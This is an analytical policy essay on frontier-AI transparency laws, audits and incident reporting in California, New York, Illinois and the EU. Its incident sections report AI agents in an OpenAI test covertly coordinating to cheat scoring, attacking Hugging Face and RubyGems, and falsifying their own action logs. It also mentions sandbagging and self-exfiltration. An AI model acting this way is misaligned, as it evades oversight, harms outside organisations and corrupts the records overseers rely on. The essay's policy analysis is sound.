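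The EU relies more on confidential reporting. A company that signs the Code gives the European Commission's AI Office a full account of each covered model and publishes a summary only where that would help to assess or reduce risk. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it complies. Fines for breaking the Act can be far larger than the American ones. A company with $20 billion in yearly sales could be fined 3% of that, or $600 million, while the fine for a single violation in California is at most $1 million.

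The state laws have drawn support from people who usually dislike regulation. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, published John Bailey's comparison of the laws, *Regulating the Frontier*, in October 2026. It concludes that mandatory transparency is "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It probably helps that the laws require little that is new. The think tank Brookings points out that much of SB 53 turns into law what the major companies already claim to do. This keeps the cost of complying low, but it also makes it harder to show that the law has changed anything.

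### What each side wants to know

Someone who sees AI as a product will want to know who uses a model, for what purpose and with what results. Useful facts would include the number of complaints about wrong medical advice, the amount of fraud the company has detected, and how many banks or hospitals depend on the same model and would all be affected if it failed. Much of this information is found outside the lab. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't manage these risks alone.

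Someone who sees AI as a potential agent will ask about dangerous capabilities, signs of deception and the models a company runs internally. Internal use matters because recursive self-improvement would happen inside the company, with systems it might never sell.

The content of the state laws fits the agent view more than the product view. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A hospital tool that missed thousands of sepsis cases, one patient at a time, would not fit the definition. Developers have to state a model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, but they don't have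 to publish usage figures or complaint logs.

The California and New York laws require developers' frameworks to cover catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. Automated research gets much less attention. SB 53 does not separately require developers to report how much AI is speeding up their own research, and Singer and colleagues list recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to address. The EU's Code does include the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider. The Code also serves the product view better than the state laws do, because a separate chapter calls for developers to document their models for the businesses that build on them. The AI Act itself requires a public summary of the training data.

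Securities laws fill part of the gap by requiring companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about their sales, contracts and risks. Anthropic had filed a disclosure of this kind by late October 2026. But investors mainly need to know about risks to the company, which can differ from risks to everyone else.

The state laws thus take a method that people with the product view generally accept and apply it to dangers that mostly worry people with the agent view. This may have helped the laws pass. It also means that even if companies complied perfectly for three years, the public could still know very little about how people use AI or how often it harms them.

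### Does disclosure change anything?

The longest record of AI companies' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers score the major developers out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, reported that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about topics such as their training data and computing power.

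The fall is hard to interpret. In 2025 the researchers added questions on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The new entrants can't explain Meta's drop from 60 to 31, which Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports as a real loss of transparency, but harder questions might explain part of it. The scores also date from before SB 53 took effect, and many of the questions concern things the law doesn't cover. The Index is therefore better evidence about voluntary disclosure than about the new laws. Its findings on voluntary disclosure are fairly discouraging, because openness depended mostly on how much each company cared about it.

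Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four developers selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing what goes into building a model. This suggests that companies might disclose more when corporate customers can question them before signing a contract. With only 13 companies, though, IBM alone can shift the average a lot.

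Disclosure laws in other fields have a longer history. In 1986, two years after a leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, the US Congress required factories to report the toxic chemicals they release each year. The government published the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, and many people concluded that publicity alone had made companies pollute less. But the factories estimated their own releases. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with data from government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that factories reported. For lead and nitric acid, the digits in the factories' figures also departed from the pattern that genuine measurements usually follow.

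Restaurant hygiene grades are the other classic case, and for years they were the textbook success of disclosure policy. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display a letter grade in 1998. In 2003 Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores rose, that customers responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined the case with better data and found that the health benefit disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards, and it fell just as much in nearby counties that had made no such change.

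AI frameworks are a weaker form of disclosure than either of these. A factory reports pounds of a named chemical, and a public inspector grades every restaurant using the same form. AI developers choose their own tests and describe their own risks, with no common unit. A diner who sees a C in the window can also eat elsewhere, but the people an AI catastrophe would hurt may never have been customers of the company that caused it.

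### Companies that grade themselves

The main weakness of these laws is that the developer writes the plan, judges its own results and chooses what to redact.

A law that punishes a company for breaking its published promises gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a voluntary safety policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that the framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable to want when the technology changes every few months, but any company would give that reason. Illinois also lets developers change their plans if they publish and justify any material change within 30 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety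 Law*, 2026), though they don't have to convince anyone that the change is justified.

The best evidence on how well a company judges itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. It agreed that the risk was low but judged the report's evidence for this inadequate, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

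METR then looked at Anthropic's August claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was also low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the company was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

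The reviewers' reasoning is more useful than their verdict. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the verdict will stop holding as models improve, and a reader who saw only the word "low" would not know that.

The October review also shows that redactions can hide weaknesses. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, but outside readers had no way to discover that their impression was too favourable.

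An even starker case followed in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had much greater access this time and could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether they mattered to its findings.

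The wording of a public safety report can matter as much as its redactions. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was not false, but it suggested a comfortable margin below two, whereas "about two" would have suggested that the company may already have passed that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees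 that the risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Self-reporting can also reveal a company's failings. In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions, including that agents with access to sensitive resources once ran without restrictions or monitoring. Anthropic didn't have to reveal these things. Critics now know more about its failings than about those of companies that admit nothing, so candour may put a company at a disadvantage. A law requiring every large developer to give the same details would remove much of that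 disadvantage, but current state laws leave most of the detail to the companies.

### What an audit can check

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues for going further. The law requires developers to follow their frameworks, but California has no systematic way to check whether they do. The state relies on news reports, tips from employees and its attorney general's suspicions.

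Illinois is the first state to require audits. From January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, a company must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that the auditors must have proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and must examine the company's internal controls as well as its compliance. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

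An audit's value depends largely on whether the auditor checks the company's compliance with its plan or the adequacy of the plan itself. Suppose a company promises in its safety plan to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 80%. A new model scores 72%, and the company releases it. A compliance auditor would check whether staff ran the test, recorded the score correctly and got the required signatures, so a company with a weak plan could pass every year. An adequacy auditor would ask why the limit is 80%, whether the test resembles what a real attacker would need, and whether the model might have done badly on purpose.

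The Illinois audit is mostly of the first kind. It covers compliance with the law's framework requirements, so an auditor could object if a company left out a required topic, such as internal use, or ignored its own rules. But the law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. METR's reviews show the difference. Anthropic had written the report it promised and METR agreed with its conclusion, which might well have satisfied a compliance auditor. METR's useful finding was that the evidence didn't support as much confidence as a reader might want.

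Checking compliance still has value because companies under commercial pressure do skip steps, and a yearly audit of their records makes it easier for staff who want to follow the rules to insist on them. A person with the product view may think this is about the right amount of supervision, since accountants similarly check a company's books without telling it how to run the business.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR doubts that anyone is ready to audit whether safety plans are adequate. Cotra argues that talk of verification is premature because AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody has settled how to measure the danger. Accountants can check a balance sheet because their profession agreed long ago on what counts as a debt, but there is no comparable agreement on what counts as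 sufficient evidence that a model won't deceive its operators.

Cotra first wants much more evidence. Investigators from outside a company would test specific hypotheses about risk and publish their methods and as many of their findings as possible. Rival companies could then copy safety measures that work, and scientists with no stake in faster development could debate the standards. Publication would also expose evaluators who are careless or too friendly to the company that gave them access. On this view, transparency and auditing are more closely linked than the laws make them, because an audit that ends in a secret report and a public "pass" would add very little to public knowledge. The redactions in METR's November study show how difficult it will be to publish findings, even for a well-connected evaluator with unusual access.

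Illinois, by contrast, tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these hardly exist yet for frontier AI safety. The 2028 start date gives people some time to write them. If they don't, auditors will probably check whatever is easiest, such as whether the right documents exist.

Another difficulty is that in Illinois the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The ban on financial interests doesn't remove the auditor's wish to be hired again next year. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests this matters a great deal. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan arranged for a randomly chosen group of factories to be assigned auditors at random, with fixed pay from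 a central fund and occasional repeat measurements to check their work. In 2013 the economists reported that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and that the factories went on to pollute less. Illinois could copy the arrangement, although AI auditors have no equivalent of the instrument that Gujarat's auditors could put in a chimney to measure pollution.

SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers against them. Its first version would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Because the certifiers would write the standards, this comes closer to auditing whether safety measures are adequate. But certifiers could lower their standards to attract customers, since developers would prefer the most lenient certifier. AB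 1405, a more modest Californian bill from the same year, would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with the state, which would publish the register and collect complaints of misconduct. The Institute for Law & AI describes a draft bill in Congress under which independent verification organisations would audit frontier developers, supervised by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models.

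All these schemes need people who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies that make them, and there are not many such people. The Carnegie study of "trust but verify" had one writer who has since joined Anthropic, another who went to the California agency that receives the companies' reports, and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, but auditors will come from the same small group.

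People with the two views would eventually want different things from a failed audit. Under the Illinois law, an auditor reports the failure and the attorney general may sue. People with the product view can accept that, and might add that customers and insurers will judge the failure for themselves. Many people with the agent view would want the developer to stop all use of the model, including inside the company, until it passes. That would make the audit a licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

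## Reporting AI incidents to governments

Officials learn from an incident report that something has gone wrong, ideally while they can still act on it, whereas safety plans and audits deal with a company's precautions.

Few governments require reports of AI incidents. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) counted four jurisdictions that had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. China's rule mainly covers what AI services produce, requiring companies to report "illegal content". The American and European rules are closer to accident reporting, but an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how much they can miss.

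### The choices behind a reporting system

Wei and Heim studied how nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and pesticides, collect incident reports. They describe any reporting system in terms of seven design choices. The last column of the table applies their scheme to California's SB 53.

| Design choice | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone responsible | Some of each |
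| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or others; to a company, a private body or a government | Developers must report and the public may, both to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers of frontier models |
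| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Review, possible sharing within government, and a yearly anonymised summary |

In a safety incident, an AI system harms people, whereas in a security incident, outsiders compromise the system, for example by stealing its weights. The difference affects what officials can publish, because news of a safety hazard helps others avoid it, while details of a security flaw may help attackers.

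The fourth row describes stages of the same danger. A model that can break out of its test environment is a hazard. Running that model on a computer with a route to the internet creates a situation in which the hazard could lead to harm. An escape that does no damage is a near miss, and one that damages somebody's systems is a harm event. Officials get no warning of the earlier stages if the law only requires reports of harm events.

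The goal of a reporting system affects every other choice in its design. Learning from failures requires frank accounts of small mistakes, so systems built for that purpose offer confidentiality and avoid punishment, whereas holding a company responsible requires its name and some way to penalise it. Wei and Heim find that systems serving both goals are rare, and suggest that a government wanting both may need to run separate systems. The EU instead uses a single reporting duty. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), written for AI used in high-risk settings such as medical devices, gives early warning and accountability as joint aims of that duty.

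### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to exploit known flaws in software. The company launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Errors in the test made some of their tasks impossible to complete.

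Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later investigated at OpenAI's offices. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to cheat the automated scoring. About 700 of these agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and compromised part of its infrastructure. The attack seemed aimed more at understanding how the scoring worked than at stealing the answers. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. The investigators found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all of it small-scale.

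OpenAI disclosed the attack to the public and to the EU. The attack caused no physical damage, so it fit poorly with reporting laws, which mostly define serious incidents by the harm they cause.

### Definitions and deadlines

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incidents", in a law that New York amended to align with California's | "Serious incidents": death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment |
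| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; between 2 and 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

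With a short deadline, officials learn of an incident sooner but get a less complete and less reliable report. OpenAI was still revising its understanding of the July attack weeks later, so any report it wrote within 72 hours would have contained gaps and probably errors. This is a good reason to require a brief first report and a fuller one later. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a first report, regular updates, and a final report once the company has resolved the incident. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report and lets it decide whether to report further, so officials may get a report that is both late and incomplete.

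The definitions matter more than the deadlines, since a company has no deadline to meet if the law doesn't count the event. The text of SB 53, available as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm.
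- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet this threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The attack injured nobody, which rules out the first and third kinds. The second kind requires harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage.

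The fourth kind is less clear. Some agents falsified their records, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not deception. But OpenAI would also have had to conclude that this behaviour showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the law gives no method for deciding that. A company that prefers not to report can therefore conclude in good faith that the behaviour showed no such increase.

### Why EU coverage was uncertain

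OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was much less certain that the law required this, so the report may not show that European law works better.

One difficulty is that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants, and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT. Of the harms it lists, only "serious harm to property" plausibly fits the attack, and "property" here appears to mean physical objects. California's law explicitly includes intangible property, but the damage has to exceed $1 billion.

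The European Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines under which serious incidents also include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. The Code of Practice has similar wording. Neither document is legally binding, but the Commission's reading carries weight because it enforces the rules. Such breaches include those carried out by a model as well as attacks on one, since the guidelines give the example of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. Herbosch finds this reading persuasive, and it fits the purpose of the rule, but no court has confirmed it.

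The other difficulty is whether the Act applies to the models. It covers models that a company has put on the EU market, and the internal model that did most of the damage was not for sale. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents were also involved, and OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, one day after the test began. Herbosch argues that Sol's part in the attack made the whole incident reportable, including the internal model's part. If OpenAI had tested only the internal model, or released Sol later, it might have had no duty to report anything to European officials.

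### The RubyGems incident

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, somebody flooded RubyGems, a public registry where Ruby programmers share code, with hundreds of suspicious packages. The registry's maintainers suspended new registrations (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). They didn't know that AI agents might be responsible.

Outside researchers linked the attack on RubyGems to OpenAI in September. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) summarises their evidence. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and they behaved like agents from another incident that OpenAI had acknowledged as its own. Many seemed to be collecting public information from British government websites. Some also tried to steal credentials, though it isn't clear whether they succeeded. The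 researchers said OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible.

OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal incident report. OpenAI also hadn't reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised forum. Euractiv suggests the company may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly.

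Another possible explanation, as Willison points out, is that OpenAI may have been unable to tell from its own records that its agents were responsible, even after the Hugging Face attack gave it good reason to look. He thinks it would be bad whether the company didn't know or knew and stayed silent. The difference matters to legislators because a clearer definition would help only if the company knew. If it didn't, the law would have to require companies to keep better track of their agents.

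### From report to lesson

In California, anyone can report a critical safety incident through the state's reporting portal, the Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The form requires only a date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. From January 2027, it will publish a yearly summary without company names.

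The first summary could be almost empty. That would be as consistent with several attacks like the one on Hugging Face as with a safe year, but readers might take it as evidence that the year was safe.

A serious incident needs investigation as well as review. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators should then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the company's remedy would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and a narrower first inquiry to establish basic facts sooner.

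The Hugging Face investigation shows how far investigators can get without legal powers. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, most of which they had to analyse with AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI was forthcoming and twice invited them back to fill gaps they had identified. But the scope it agreed in advance left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also said they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

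A government investigator who could demand records would worry less about whether a company would invite them back. But companies might respond by writing less down and sending a lawyer to every interview.

European officials have some power of this kind. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that in October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked them for more information. So officials can lack the facts they need even after a company discloses an incident.

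Lessons from an incident then have to reach the people who can use them, especially other developers whose agents might do the same thing. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but not to other developers. Most of what the public knows about the July attack comes from OpenAI's own publications and the METR investigation, neither of which California's incident-reporting rules required.

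### Proposed changes to California's law

After the attack, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) makes the most detailed proposals for the reporting rules in its *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*.

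LawAI's main objection is that the law waits for physical harm or requires a judgment that nobody can make with confidence. A foreign government could steal the weights of a leading model, for example, and the developer would often have no duty to tell the state. LawAI recommends these changes:

- Developers should report observable events, whether or not they cause harm. These include theft of unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously, and damage to critical infrastructure. Developers should also have to maintain reasonable ways of detecting such events, so that ignorance is not a convenient excuse.
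- They should report near misses, and anything else they believe matters for public safety, public health or national security.
- The duty should cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, including internal models and those still in training. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public information does not show whether OpenAI's internal model was above that line. Better algorithms will also make smaller models more dangerous.
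- The Office of Emergency Services should be able to add new kinds of incident by regulation, without waiting for the legislature.
- It should have the power to demand records and testimony, order a company to investigate particular questions, bring in outside experts and publish findings. Companies should preserve evidence for five years.
- Large developers should send the state a risk report every three months, and an update within 24 hours if a risk rises well above the level they last reported. At present they summarise whatever assessments of internal use they choose to make, so a company can tell the state less by assessing less.
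- The state should be able to share reports with federal and other state agencies, warn developers who have the same weakness in confidence, and publish anonymised findings.

The best part of this proposal is that it defines incidents by observable events. An engineer can establish whether a model attacked another company's computers. But Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree with the AI Futures Project about whether the attack "materially increased" the chance of catastrophe, however good the evidence. A definition based on events lets people report the attack without settling that dispute first.

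Governments would probably struggle with the number of reports. An agent that edits a file after being told to leave it alone has, in a sense, got around its developer's controls. If a company runs millions of agents, that could happen many times a day. An office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. Singer and colleagues include triage, or how officials decide which reports need attention first, among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks. A workable rule would probably require a full report within days of an escape or an outside attack, but only a periodic count of minor violations.

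California's official recommendations followed in November. They include expanded incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but the legislature has not yet made them law.

### Which events should count

People with the product view would count harm to people and property, such as deaths after bad medical advice, money lost to fraud and data that an agent deleted. People with the agent view care more about a model that escapes control, even if it does no damage, because they expect a more capable model to do the same thing with worse results.

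The next table shows how three definitions apply to five invented events, assuming each model is on sale in Europe and large enough for the laws to cover.

| Event | SB 53 today | EU rules | LawAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient dies after following a chatbot's advice | No | Probably | Only if the developer thinks it matters for public health or safety |
| Criminals use a model to cheat a company out of $25 million | No | Doubtful, because the loss is not physical | Only if the developer thinks it matters for public safety |
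| Thieves copy a model's secret weights and injure nobody | No | Probably, under the Commission's guidelines | Yes |
| A model breaks into another company's network and causes modest damage | Not unless deception shows greater catastrophic risk | Probably, under the guidelines | Yes |
| A model tries to escape from a test and fails | Not unless deception shows greater catastrophic risk | Unclear | Yes, as a near miss |

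LawAI's amendments would make California's SB 53 much more useful to people who see AI as an agent, but would add little for those who see it as a product. This is partly because SB 53 covers catastrophes, while other laws cover faulty products and fraud. Someone who sees AI as a product could still reasonably object that the state would learn about every failed escape attempt by an AI but very few of the deaths involving AI.

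The two kinds of event also need different groups to report them. A handful of companies can see what happens inside their test environments, but evidence of everyday harm is scattered among hospitals, banks, schools and users. Wei and Heim compare AI to pesticides. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and most state governments all contribute information about pesticide injuries, because no manufacturer could know about them all. AI has no comparable system, and some developers don't give users a proper way to report harm.

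Both sides can support reporting near misses. Engineers with no interest in superintelligence still want to know about a valve that stuck and then came loose, since it may stick again. For the same reason, someone who sees AI as a product can support reports of AI escapes that caused no damage. The two sides may still disagree about how many officials the state should hire to read the reports.

### What news reports miss

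Without official figures, researchers rely on public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which is among the best known. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, and editors check them and publish the ones they accept. Wei and Heim consider such databases a good first step, but note that they have little support from industry and often lack the details an engineer would need to prevent a repeat. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society groups.

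Much of what these contributors know comes from the news, so the database reflects what journalists cover. A famous company's chatbot insulting a customer makes a better story than a scheduling tool that makes thousands of small mistakes. Harms in countries with few technology reporters may never appear. Journalists also can't report an event inside a company unless someone tells them about it.

Trends in a database built from news reports are particularly unreliable. Suppose AI causes 1,000 incidents in each of two years, and journalists cover 2% of them in the first year and 5% in the second. The database would add 20 incidents in the first year and 50 in the second, a 150% increase, even though only the coverage had changed. A count is also hard to interpret without knowing how much people used AI in the same period.

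Official systems miss a great deal too. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of the reporting of medicines' side effects and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Drug regulators still find the reports useful, because a cluster of unusual cases can reveal a danger even when most cases go unreported. The AI Incident Database can do the same for visible harms, but it would not have helped with the RubyGems incident, which for four months looked like an ordinary attack by human hackers.

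### What aviation has that AI lacks

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

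The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a confidential reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines, removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. In return, the FAA normally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. Wei and Heim call the programme, now named the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator.

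A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can't make rules or fine airlines, and it lets manufacturers and outside experts take part, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

AI has few of the conditions that make this work:

- The recipient is not clearly separate from the people who punish. California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't itself sue companies, but the state's attorney general does, and the law lets either of them pass incident reports on to other parts of government.
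- Anonymity is difficult when only a few companies build frontier models. Removing an airline's name can hide one pilot among many thousands, but a report about 1,200 agents in a hacking test would identify its source to anybody in the industry.
- No public body has the standing, staff and legal right to investigate every serious AI accident.
- Airlines fly the same aircraft, so a warning about one usually applies to others. AI companies keep their training methods secret, and an honest account of why a model misbehaved could help a competitor.
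- Pilots know what they did. An AI company may have to reconstruct an incident from the records of agents that have tampered with them.

Aviation also has a regulator whose penalties pilots fear, which is the only reason a promise not to punish them is valuable. SB 53 fines companies for breaking its reporting and transparency rules or their own published plans, but not for attacks by their agents. California therefore has less to offer companies that report their own incidents than the FAA has to offer pilots.

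### Penalties and candour

A simple calculation shows how a company might decide whether to report. Let *L* be what it will lose if an incident becomes known, including lawsuits and customers. Let *q* be the chance that the incident will become known anyway, and *F* the fine for not reporting it. Reporting costs *L*. Staying silent costs *q*(*L* + *F*) on average. A company that cares only about money will therefore report if

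*L* ≤ *qF* / (1 − *q*).

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If a company thinks there is a 50% chance that the truth will come out, it will report incidents that would cost it up to $1 million. At 20%, the limit falls to $250,000, and at 90% it rises to $9 million. An incident that would cost a large AI company less than $9 million is unlikely to be very serious. The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in yearly sales $600 million, which would raise the limit at 20% to $150 million.

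Companies also care about their reputations and about keeping officials' trust, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack even though California's law didn't require it to. But a reporting system should not depend on the company being unusually open or the victim being skilled enough to trace the attack.

Given this inequality, a government can encourage reporting by raising the fine for failing to report, making unreported incidents more likely to be discovered, or reducing what companies lose by reporting. Whistleblowers and outside researchers help with discovery. The EU has taken a small step towards reducing what companies lose. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, a company that reports a serious incident does not admit wrongdoing by doing so. Herbosch would go further, with either a safe harbour like aviation's or a promise that the AI Office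 will treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them.

People with the product view have particular reason to be wary of a broad safe harbour for reported incidents, because they rely on liability and a company could escape it by reporting promptly. The safe harbour would also reward a company that reports the same kind of accident every month and fixes nothing. People with the agent view may accept more immunity in exchange for early warnings, because they doubt that a lawsuit after a catastrophe would do much good.

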